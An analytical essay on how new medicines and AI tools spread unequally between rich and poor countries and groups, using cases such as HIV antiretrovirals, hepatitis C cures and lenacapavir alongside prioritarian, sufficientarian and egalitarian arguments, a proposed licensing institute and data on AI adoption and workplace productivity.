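A drug on sale in a capital city's private pharmacies counts as launched, even if most patients cannot afford it or have no doctor to prescribe it. Launch data therefore show the earliest date anyone could benefit.

*Accessibility of Biologic Drugs in Morocco* reports that 13.7% of the biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that won international approval between 2015 and late 2025 were available in Morocco. Public insurance would reimburse only about 11% of those, so a Moroccan patient without private means could hope to get roughly 1.5% of the newly approved biologics.

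Rich countries have the same problem in a milder form. pharmaphorum's *European study shows inequality in access to new medicines* describes a survey by the drug industry's European trade body, which found that almost half of 168 medicines approved between 2021 and 2024 were unavailable to patients in Europe. The industry has an interest in blaming government pricing, but the result helps explain how launches can speed up without patients noticing.

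Older, cheaper medicines can also be hard to get. MedAccess' *What's the latest on global access to medicines* summarises a study that found that over a third of the world's people face barriers to getting essential medicines, and that in some regions one course of treatment costs several days' wages. Falling prices are not enough if public clinics run out of stock.

*Development, launch, and scale-up of health products* (Mao, Hodges and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long 59 products, including vaccines, drugs, bed nets and diagnostic tests, took to go from launch to use in low- and middle-income countries. The median time from first launch in one of these countries to 20% uptake across them was 3.8 years, or 5.0 without Covid-19 products. Both figures are rough, because the researchers chose the products partly on the advice of experts and almost 16% of the values were missing, many of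 which they filled in with medians from similar products. They used 20% uptake because later milestones had less data, and at that point four in five of the people who could benefit may still not have the product.

### Who benefits first within a country

The epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, which predicts that wealthier people take up a new health intervention first, so inequality initially rises. As coverage grows, the middle of society catches up, until only the poorest lag behind.

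Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, tested this on 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015. For each survey, they divided families into fifths by wealth and calculated the share of births in each fifth that took place in a health facility. Where few women gave birth in facilities, the richest fifth was far ahead of the other four. Where at least 60% did, the poorest fifth trailed the rest. The gap between the groups was widest when around 50% of births nationally took place in facilities.

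The rise and fall of the gap is partly arithmetic, because there can be no gap when nobody has a service or when everybody does. Who falls behind at each stage is more informative, since the middle groups could have stayed with the poorest all the way. The test is also limited because giving birth in a clinic is a long-established practice, not a new invention. Much of the evidence compares countries at different levels of coverage, so it does not prove that every country will follow the same path.

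Victora and colleagues argue that when only the rich have a service, governments should remove whatever is stopping most people from using it, and that when only the poorest lack it, governments should concentrate on them. In the four-policy example, a universal basic version serves the first aim and targeted provision the second. A prioritarian and a sufficientarian could therefore both favour the universal basic version in the first decade of a memory drug and targeted provision in the third.

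How a service is delivered also affects the gap between rich and poor. Leventhal, Crochemore-Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Delivery channels and socioeconomic inequalities in coverage*, compared services for mothers and children in 36 countries. For births in a health facility, the median gap in coverage between the richest and poorest ends of the population was 46.7 percentage points. For polio vaccination, which health workers often take to communities, it was 12.1 points. Both services had median coverage above 70%, so overall coverage alone does not explain the difference. If the same holds for capability gains, a pill that a community nurse can hand out would reach rich and poor people more evenly than a brain implant that requires a surgeon.

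Gaps within a country can also close quickly. *Has India's national rural health mission reduced inequities in maternal health services?* uses an index on which 1 means that rich and poor women are equally likely to give birth in a facility. In the poorer states that the programme focused on, the index fell from 14.5 in the late 1990s to 11.7 in the early 2000s, before the programme began, and then to 1.3 by 2011–12. The programme may not account for the whole fall, since the gap was already narrowing and a ratio like this tends to shrink as coverage grows.

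Besides being able to afford a new medicine, people have to hear about it, trust it and follow the instructions. In a 2008 study of the United States, the economists Sherry Glied and Adriana Lleras-Muney found that education improved survival more for diseases where medicine had progressed more. They measured progress against each disease by the number of drugs available and by how fast its death rate was changing, and used differences in compulsory schooling laws to isolate the effect of education. They suggest that better-educated people are the first to use new treatments. If so, a steady stream of new treatments could make the survival gap between more and less educated people permanent, even if each treatment eventually reached everybody.

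*What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc 2012) reviewed evidence on public health measures outside medical care, mostly in richer countries. Media campaigns seemed to widen health inequalities in some cases, while higher tobacco prices and the direct provision of resources seemed to narrow them. There was too little evidence to judge many kinds of measure. This suggests that offering everyone an enhancement and advertising it well might still favour people who are already healthy and educated.

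### The people who die waiting

Once a medicine reaches everyone, the gap in access among the living closes, but people who died before it came never benefit. Wouters and Kuha's figures imply that new medicines reach the median low-income country 5.3 years later than the median high-income country. If a disease kills 15% of its patients each year, 58% of the patients in the low-income country who are ill when the medicine reaches the high-income country will die before it reaches their own. Shorter delays matter too. Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs*, studied 12 cancer drugs that were approved in Europe an average of 242 days later than in the United States, and linked delays in access to a potential loss of years of life.

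The four-policy example can include such deaths. Suppose the company sells its treatment freely and the best-off group rises to 120 straight away. Years later, a cheap copy raises the middle group to 62 and the worst-off group to 35, but a share d of the worst-off group dies before the copy arrives, with a final score of 21. The alternative is to provide the universal basic version from the start, with final scores of 35, 62 and 90.

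Someone who maximises total welfare would choose open sale even if the entire worst-off group died waiting, because the total would still be 203, against 187 for the universal version. A prioritarian who uses log w would switch to the universal version if more than 56% of that group died waiting, and one who uses −1/w would switch above 15%. With a delay of 5.3 years, those shares correspond to diseases that kill about 14% and 3% of patients a year. The case for letting the rich buy first weakens as the spread slows and the disease becomes deadlier. The calculation leaves out any effect on the company's willingness to develop the treatment, which could strengthen that case.

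A sufficientarian who sets the threshold at 30 would count all these deaths against open sale, because each person died without having had enough and no later benefit can change that. None of the deaths would count against open sale if the threshold were 20, which is a reason to doubt that 20 is enough.

An egalitarian would prefer the universal version even if nobody died, because it leaves a smaller gap between the best and worst off. But if egalitarians compared only people now alive, the deaths of the worst off would make society appear more equal. To avoid that conclusion, they have to compare whole lives, including those that ended before the treatment arrived.

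## What closed the gap for some treatments and not for others

Wouters and Kuha found that essential medicines took a median of 8.0 years to reach low-income countries, but some treatments have moved much faster. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, reached Eswatini five months after the FDA approved it for that use in 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. The table compares it with four other cases. The prices cover different quantities (a year, a course, a dose, a pen), so they cannot be compared between rows.

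| Treatment | First approval | Price in rich countries | Price in poorer countries | People reached | What widened access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV antiretrovirals | 1987 | Over $10,000 a year (2000) | $350 a year (2001), under $45 (2023) | 400,000 in poorer countries (2003), 32.1 million worldwide (2025) | Generic competition and donor money |
| Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C | 2013 | $84,000 a course | $900 a course in Egypt (2014), later under $100 | 12.5 million worldwide (2022) | Licences and a national testing programme |
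| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | $19.50 a dose | Free to 92 countries | Under 10% of people in low-income countries (2021), 57% in the 92 countries (2023) | Pooled purchase and donated doses, both late |
| Semaglutide, for diabetes and obesity | 2017 | Nearly $1,000 a month (2025) | About $20 a pen (2026) | No reliable count | Patents ending |
| Lenacapavir, for HIV prevention | 2025 | $28,000 a year | $40 a year for generics | 66,000 in nine African countries (mid-2026) | Early licences and donor orders |

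### HIV drugs

The FDA approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987, and it cost up to $10,000 a year. Combinations of three drugs, which turned HIV from a fatal disease into a manageable one, arrived in the mid-1990s at a similar price. Almost nobody in Africa could afford them. Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Indian companies could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a combination for $350 a year. Two months later 39 drug companies, embarrassed by protests around the world, dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain.

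Even $350 was far more than most African governments spent on a person's health in a year. Two donor programmes, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (begun in 2002) and the US government's PEPFAR (begun in 2003), made up much of the difference. Low prices let them treat more people with the same money. A billion dollars buys a year of drugs for 100,000 patients at $10,000 each, almost 2.9 million at $350, and about 22 million at $45. The donors' large orders in turn gave generic manufacturers a reason to expand and cut costs.

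According to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), the share of people with HIV who were on treatment rose from 24% in 2010 to 78% in 2025. Among children with HIV it was only 54%, which left more than 580,000 untreated.

### A cure for hepatitis C

Sofosbuvir made it possible to cure most cases of hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver, with about 12 weeks of pills. Its maker, Gilead, charged $84,000 a course in the United States. In 2014 it offered the drug for $900 a course to Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, and licensed Indian companies to sell copies in 91 countries. Egyptian companies made their own versions, and a course there eventually cost less than $100.

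Cheap pills alone were not enough to close the gap in hepatitis C treatment, because the infection can go unnoticed for decades. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Egypt tested about 50 million adults and offered free treatment to those who needed it, using its own money and a World Bank loan. In 2023 the WHO reported that Egypt had diagnosed 87% of people with the virus and treated 93% of those, or about four in five overall. Worldwide, only about one in five had received treatment by the end of 2022, although many other countries could buy equally cheap pills. Mass testing probably explains much of the difference. It was also a better investment in Egypt than it would be in most countries, because infection was so common that each test was more likely to find a patient.

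### COVID-19 vaccines

Rich countries ordered COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. The US government agreed in July 2020 to pay $19.50 a dose for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which Britain authorised that December. By then, countries with about 16% of the world's people had reserved more than half of the available doses.

COVAX, a purchasing pool led by the WHO and two vaccine organisations, was supposed to give poorer countries the same chance to order early. But its money came later, and it relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports. COVAX delivered just under a billion doses that year, about half what it had planned. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than seven in ten in high-income countries.

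When COVAX closed in December 2023, 57% of people in the 92 poorer countries it supplied for free had completed a first course, compared with 67% worldwide. By the time the gap was this small, many people whom the vaccine could have saved had died. The main obstacle in 2021 was a shortage of doses rather than price, since these countries paid nothing. Buyers who had paid first got doses first. Permission to copy the vaccines would have helped only slowly, because other manufacturers also needed the equipment and know-how.

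### Semaglutide

Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, spread without a large donor programme. For more than eight years it mainly reached people with money or good insurance. Then its Indian patent expired in March 2026, and generic manufacturers entered the market. Jomard (2026) reports in *The GLP-1 Patent Split* that Indian copies cost a fraction of the branded price. Couri (2026) reports in *Canetas de Ozempic a 100 reais* ("Ozempic pens for 100 reais", or roughly $20) that the Indian versions multiplied sales, and expects Brazil to follow.

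Canada has also approved a generic version of Ozempic from the South African company Aspen (BNN Bloomberg, *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry*, 2026), and South Africa has approved one from India's Sun Pharma (ARY News, *Sun Pharma wins approval to launch generic Ozempic*, 2026). The original maker, Novo Nordisk, responded to the competition with a cheaper copy of its own (Bizcommunity, *Novo Nordisk enters the chat with launch of cheaper Ozempic copy*). The American patent lasts into the 2030s, so some Indians can now buy a generic that Americans cannot.

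The headline of Mohan's *No longer just for the rich* (2026) sums up the hopeful view of the Indian experience. Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, is more doubtful, arguing that poorer countries have a greater burden of metabolic disease and that drug companies will still make access difficult. Rising sales cannot settle this disagreement because they don't show how poor the new buyers are.

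### Lenacapavir

Planning to supply poorer countries with lenacapavir began before the drug was on sale for HIV prevention. In 2024 Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to Medical Brief. While those companies prepared, Gilead sold its own version at cost to PEPFAR and the Global Fund. The branded drug, which needs only two injections a year, costs about $28,000 annually, roughly 700 times the $40 generic price reported in Radar Africa's *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*.

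The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls lenacapavir the first new HIV prevention product to reach richer and poorer countries in the same year. Eight African countries had started more than 11,000 people on it by April 2026 (Clinton Health Access Initiative, 2026), and nearly 66,000 people in nine countries had started by the middle of the year (aidsmap, *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*). South Africa alone had reached 55,123 by 7 September (allAfrica, *Over 55,000 People Initiated On Groundbreaking Lenacapavir*, 2026). By November the injection had reached 17 African countries (AVAC, *Source of Lenacapavir for PrEP Supply to Early Adopter Countries*, 2026), and the first generic doses had arrived in Zambia (The Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

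The rollout began quickly but remains small. The donors aim to reach 3 million people by 2028, while UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) estimates that 20 million need HIV prevention drugs of some kind. By the time of aidsmap's count, donors had delivered only about 14% of the doses planned for the nine countries in 2026.

Low uptake of older prevention drugs is another reason for caution. Daily pills that prevent HIV have existed for more than a decade, yet Think Global Health (2025) reports that fewer than 4 million people use them, against a UNAIDS target of 21.2 million. Two injections a year are easier to keep up than a daily pill, but people still have to know about them, reach a clinic and feel safe asking for them.

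Gilead's lenacapavir licences cover 120 countries but exclude Brazil, which took part in the drug's trials. UNAIDS says Brazil is considering overriding the patent. i-Base, an HIV information service, reports that activists have criticised the secrecy of the price the Global Fund pays Gilead, which makes it harder for other buyers to judge whether their own price is fair.

### Comparing the tools

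Governments, companies and donors used several tools in these cases, and each leaves a different problem unsolved.

| Tool | Who controls it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered prices: the company charges poorer countries less | The company | Egypt's $900 course of sofosbuvir | The lower price may still be far above the cost of production |
| Voluntary licence: the company lets others make copies | The company | Lenacapavir in 120 countries | Often omits middle-income countries |
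| Compulsory licence: a government permits copies without the company's consent | The government | Efavirenz, an HIV drug, in Brazil in 2007 | Needs a capable manufacturer and may provoke retaliation |
| Pooled purchase: many buyers order together | The buyers | Global Fund orders of HIV drugs | Richer buyers can order first |
| Prizes: a fund pays inventors for results | The funder | None of the five cases | Inventors must trust that the money will still be there |
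| Donor funding | Donor governments and charities | HIV treatment | Donors can stop paying |

Tiered prices and voluntary licences involve the least conflict because the company agrees to them. Licences usually lower prices more, since several manufacturers then compete. But a company has little reason to license a country whose richer citizens will pay a high price, so middle-income countries such as Brazil can pay more than their poorer neighbours even though many of their citizens are poor.

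A compulsory licence gives those countries some bargaining power. In 2007 Brazil was paying $1.59 a pill for efavirenz. It rejected the manufacturer's offer of a 30% discount, issued a licence and bought Indian copies for about $0.45. In August 2017, while Malaysia was preparing a compulsory licence for sofosbuvir, Gilead added the country to its voluntary scheme. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of a licence influenced Gilead. Malaysia issued its licence the next month anyway.

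The two cases with the widest coverage each needed more than one tool. Generic competition brought the price of HIV drugs close to the cost of production, and donors then paid for people who still could not afford them. Egypt combined a low price with a search for patients. Semaglutide has had only the fall in price.

### What the aid cuts did

International development aid fell by 23% in 2025, the sharpest drop on record. International funding for HIV fell by 18%, from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms*. Total HIV resources fell by only 6% because some governments spent more of their own money, The Financial Express reports.

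HIV treatment held up better than prevention. The number of people on treatment rose by 2.7% in 2025, compared with about 4% a year before. Across 62 countries, the number of people who received preventive drugs at least once in the year fell by 38%. In one donor government's programme, funding for condoms fell by 93%, and the programme supported 22% fewer HIV tests in countries where HIV is common. UNAIDS says that governments used their own money to protect treatment first.

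Protecting HIV treatment over prevention was an understandable choice. A patient who loses HIV drugs may die, and the clinic knows who that patient is, whereas nobody can identify the person who will become infected next year because a prevention programme closed. But each new infection means decades of treatment, so cutting prevention may cost governments more later. The effect on infections can't be measured yet because the data arrive with a delay.

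Donors paid for about 80% of HIV prevention in sub-Saharan Africa. They covered 90% of the cost of treatment in western and central Africa but 38% in eastern and southern Africa. Brazil increased the number of people using HIV prevention drugs by 41% over the past year, and Ethiopia and Uganda also acted to widen access, partly with domestic money.

### Who came first

HIV programmes set a threshold for treatment based on a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A healthy adult usually has more than 500 per microlitre of blood. In the early 2000s the WHO advised poorer countries to start treatment when the count fell below 200. It raised the threshold to 350 in 2009 and 500 in 2013, and in 2015 it recommended treating everyone with HIV. This resembles sufficientarianism with a threshold that rises as resources grow, although the WHO also made the change because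 research had shown that patients did better if they started early.

Egypt gave hepatitis C drugs first to patients with advanced liver damage, as a prioritarian might, and opened the programme to others as supplies grew. This worked well because the treatment lasts 12 weeks, so the next group could start once the sickest patients were cured. Drugs that people take for life don't free up supply in this way.

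COVAX initially planned to allocate doses in proportion to population, giving each participating country enough for up to 20% of its people before any country got more. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected in 2020 that equal percentages ignore how badly each country is suffering. A country with many old people needed more doses than a younger country of the same size, so equal shares did not treat people in danger equally. But equal shares were easy for governments to agree on and hard for them to manipulate.

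The distribution of lenacapavir is closer to maximising. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, said it chose to concentrate on the places where the drug would do the most good. PEPFAR emphasises preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and 71% of the first South African recipients were female, mostly pregnant or breastfeeding. Protecting a mother can also protect her child, but a programme guided by risk alone would spend more on sex workers and people who inject drugs. UNAIDS estimates that, worldwide, sex workers are 17 times as likely to acquire HIV as adults in general, and people who inject drugs are 34 times as likely.

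Semaglutide has mostly gone to people who could pay for it, as under open sale in the four-policy example. Generic competition has let more people afford it, but access still mostly depends on ability to pay.

### A proposed international institute

*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the lawyer Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes replacing these separate efforts with a standing body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. Countries would create it by treaty, and its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences, country by country, for inventions that are spreading too slowly.

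An invention spreads "too slowly" if its slow spread worsens a serious injustice, or if faster spread would do much to reduce one. One kind of injustice that counts is extreme deprivation, such as hunger or serious preventable disease. The other, called basic political and economic inequality, covers seriously unjust gaps in political power and exclusion from important forms of cooperation. These two were chosen because most theories of justice condemn them, so the institute can begin work while egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians continue to disagree. In practice the standard combines a floor with a relational form of equality, much as Faden and Powers do.

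The institute would act in stages:

1. It puts an invention on a watchlist and privately notifies the company.
2. If access does not improve, it issues a public warning.
3. It publishes a proposal for a licence, takes comments and puts the proposal to a vote.
4. If the vote succeeds, the company gets a last chance to change its policy.
5. The country concerned may then issue the licence, which lasts between one and ten years and applies only there.

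An assembly of perhaps 32 members would vote on licences, with eight members each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and patent-holding companies. Approving a licence would take a large overall majority and a majority in three of the four groups. Developing countries and charities could therefore not approve one without support from another group, and companies could not block one alone. An independent tribunal would hear appeals and could penalise governments or companies that threatened a country for using a licence.

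Buchanan, Cole and Keohane oppose paying no compensation, because that would discourage invention, especially for the poor, and oppose paying the full monopoly value, because that would reward the behaviour the institute is supposed to prevent. They suggest a "fair price" above the 2% to 5% royalties usual for compulsory licences. The institute would pay it directly with money from member states, so that patients would not pay it through higher prices. They expect the institute to use the power rarely, because the threat should persuade most companies to cut prices first. Malaysia's experience with sofosbuvir gives some support to this.

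They compare their plan with one by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, under which inventors could give up their normal patent rights on a drug in return for payments based on how much disease it prevents. They doubt that companies would volunteer, since companies would have to trust governments to fund the scheme for decades and experts to measure each drug's effect fairly. As evidence of how governments keep such promises, they cite a 1970 UN resolution in which rich countries agreed to work towards giving 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2007, only five small European countries exceeded that target.

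### Objections to the institute

That evidence also counts against Buchanan, Cole and Keohane's own plan. Their institute would need large sums available at short notice to pay compensation, and the fall in aid in 2025 shows how quickly donors can change their minds. They reply that countries already make commitments of this kind to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They also say their institute would need much less money than Pogge's fund, but this is true only if companies believe the threat and licences stay rare.

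Papaioannou (2012), in *Innovation and Development in Search of a Political Theory of Justice*, objects that the plan still relies on profit to motivate invention. Following G. A. Cohen, Papaioannou argues that people can also be driven by the wish to achieve and excel, so a more equal society need not accept inequality to get innovation. This is plausible for individual scientists but less so for a company that must raise hundreds of millions of dollars for trials.

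Papaioannou's political objection is stronger. Drug companies spend heavily on lobbying, and the powerful states where they are based would have to ratify the treaty. Anomaly (2012), reviewing a later book in which Buchanan repeats the proposal, calls it "quixotic", partly because the costs would fall on a small number of firms in a few powerful countries. Papaioannou would rely on public campaigns instead. The HIV case shows that campaigns can work, but they depend on public sympathy, and dying patients attract it more easily than healthy people who cannot afford to improve their memory.

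The proposed licence also makes sense only where monopoly pricing keeps people from getting the invention, as Buchanan, Cole and Keohane accept. It would have done little for access to COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, when factories could not keep up with demand, or for people with undiagnosed hepatitis C. Companies that expected to lose their rights in a small market might also launch there later, as Cockburn and colleagues' findings on patents and price controls suggest.

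### From medicines to enhancements

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane point out that enhancements pose a different problem from drugs for neglected tropical diseases. Companies don't need extra incentives to develop a treatment that adds healthy years or sharpens memory, because rich customers will pay for it. The danger is that others get it too late or never.

Like Faden and Powers, they worry that unenhanced people could be shut out of a society in which most people are enhanced. They argue that just as a courthouse without ramps unjustly excludes someone in a wheelchair, it would be unjust to exclude people who lack an enhancement from important kinds of work. This comparison does not give the institute a reason to act over smaller advantages.

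The medicines above are an uncertain guide to how enhancements would spread, because donors provided much of the money behind the best results. Those donors were responding to millions of deaths, and to a virus that people can stop passing on if they are treated. Few donors would pay to improve the memories of healthy people, and in 2025 several cut even programmes that prevent a deadly disease. If an enhancement spreads to poorer countries, its users or their governments will probably have to pay for it.

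Semaglutide is the closest precedent. It treats disease, but many people also buy it to lose weight when they have no medical need to, and rich customers paid for years before copies appeared. This suggests that copies can bring the price down, but that everyone else may wait years for them. Many factories can make semaglutide, whereas a brain implant needs a surgeon and embryo selection needs an IVF clinic, so neither of those would become cheap just because a patent ended.

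The institute's licences would also be harder to use for a memory drug. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane reassure companies that they would keep their rights in the countries where access is adequate, which is where they earn most of their money. This works for a malaria drug, but if the people who cannot afford a memory drug live in Ohio, a licence would have to cover the United States, the company's most profitable market. The compensation would be far larger, and so would the effect on the incentive to invent.

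Lenacapavir suggests a better model for poor countries, in which the company charges high prices in rich markets and licenses cheap copies elsewhere from the start. In the four-policy example, suppose the best-off group buys the treatment at full price and reaches 120, while cheap copies immediately raise the other groups to 35 and 62. The total is 217, higher than under any of the four policies. Prioritarians would also prefer this outcome to all four unless ε is above about 2.2, in which case they would choose targeted provision. Sufficientarians with a threshold of 40 would choose targeted provision too, because licensing leaves the worst-off group 5 points short.

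An egalitarian would point out that the gap between top and bottom is 85, compared with 55 under the universal basic version. The example also leaves out positional effects, which distinguish enhancements from HIV drugs. An American who pays $28,000 for lenacapavir loses nothing when a Zambian gets it for $40. Parents who paid for a competitive advantage would lose part of it if everyone else could buy the same thing cheaply, so they might oppose the kind of licences that patients in rich countries have had little reason to oppose.

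## How access to AI is spreading, and who gains from equal access

An AI developer can open an assistant to most of the world on the day of release, because users need little more than a phone and an internet connection. A medicine reaches a new country only after its maker has won approval and set up distribution there. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by mid-2026 nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people were using generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. People in richer countries are still much more likely to use it, and not everyone who uses the same tool gains from it.

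### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The company starts from anonymous usage data on its own software and adjusts for access to devices and for mobile use in each of 147 economies (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). In the table, the Global North is roughly the rich countries and the Global South the poorer ones. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the latest from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

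| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide Microsoft describes is widening in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has hardly changed because use has grown by similar proportions in both. Relative measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, would therefore show little change. If the South keeps adding about three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's present level around 2030.

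The total number of users is much less certain. Microsoft's latest estimate, that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide use AI, implies about a billion users in that age group, while the World Bank's *Making AI work* puts monthly users above 3 billion. Trends within one series are therefore more reliable than any single total.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which uses OpenAI's own data, found especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries. OpenAI said that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The gap between countries can widen even when use grows faster in the poorer ones. If use rises from 1% to 4% in a poorer country and from 30% to 40% in a richer one, the gap grows from 29 to 36 percentage points.

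Even a free AI tool cannot help people who are offline. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 2 billion people do not use the internet. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, so even if everyone online in low-income countries used AI, about two-thirds of people there would be left out. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country and 6.1% in the least developed ones, and a larger share for anyone who earns less than average. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, which optimists about enhancement often cite as a luxury that reached everybody.

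Language also affects AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text to train models on.

In September 2025 data on its Claude models, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use among working-age people. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. This does not prove that higher income causes higher use, since richer countries also have better connections and more office work. Anthropic (2026) reports that work is the most common use overall, but that coursework use is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person and personal use is highest in rich ones. If students in poorer countries are learning more as a result, the usage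 figures understate what those countries are gaining.

Some gaps within countries are closing. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's index projected that Claude use per person would even out across American states in two to five years if the trend continued. The share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. The gap by education is still wide. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans with a degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not studied beyond high school. Internet access is also uneven worldwide, at 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside.

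User counts don't show who controls AI. In July 2026, a panel of scientists appointed through the United Nations published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. According to Media Rights Agenda's summary, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, countries are also divided by their capacity to build computing infrastructure, train specialists and regulate AI. The panel counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no active part in the main discussions of AI governance. Relational egalitarians should care about this even if everyone in those countries had the best available assistant, because people elsewhere would still decide how it worked.

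### Falling prices and a moving frontier

AI gets cheaper much faster than medicines do. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

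*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. It measures the cost of completing a whole benchmark rather than the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, so a lower price per token does not always make the answer cheaper. Roodman and Bye also measure the cost of answers, and say their figures should not be read as exact. Part of any fall may also come from companies selling at a loss with investors' money, which they may not do forever.

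These rates allow a rough estimate of how long poorer users must wait. Suppose someone can spend a hundredth as much per question as a rich user. They will be able to afford a new level of ability after about 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, or about 2.9 years if prices fall fivefold. Prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level, so the real wait could be shorter. By comparison, the median low-income country waited 5.3 years longer for essential medicines than the median high-income one.

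The person in this example never catches up, though, because a better and more expensive model will have appeared by then. *The Price of Progress* attributes much of the improvement in AI to models that cost more to run. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a subscription that gives more access to its strongest models for $200 a month, ten times the price of its standard one. A year's subscription costs more than the average person in Malawi earns in a year.

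How much the wait matters depends on what people use the tool for. A farmer who asks how to treat a sick goat needs an accurate answer, which a two-year-old model may be able to give. A small business in a contract dispute is worse off if the other side has a much better model, even if its own model improves every year. Falling prices are therefore very good news for sufficientarians with a fixed threshold, but less reassuring for anyone who thinks that what counts as enough depends on what other people have.

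### Losing access

People can also lose access suddenly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

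Developers also restrict access themselves. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies whose majority owners are in countries it does not supply, such as China, citing security reasons. There may be good grounds for all of these restrictions.

Even so, someone who depends on a hosted assistant to run a business or manage an illness could fall below a threshold within a day if they lost access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are safer in this respect because a developer cannot take back a copy already on somebody's computer. However, they usually lag behind the best hosted models, and large ones need expensive hardware.

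### Who gains when everyone has the same tool

The most cited evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave some agents an AI assistant earlier than others. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The 2023 version of the paper compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who lacked it. The version published in 2025 also found small declines in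 quality among the best agents.

The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the best agents, and passed their habits on to everyone else. This complicates the argument that people deserve a return on what they contribute to AI, because the agents whose skills the company copied gained the least from the copying.

Experiments with other short, well-defined tasks found a similar pattern. Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 453 college-educated professionals to write press releases and similar documents, and gave half of them ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time, their work scored 18% higher, and the gap between stronger and weaker writers shrank. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, it improved the work of below-average consultants by 43% and of above-average ones by 17%. But on a problem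 chosen to mislead it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without.

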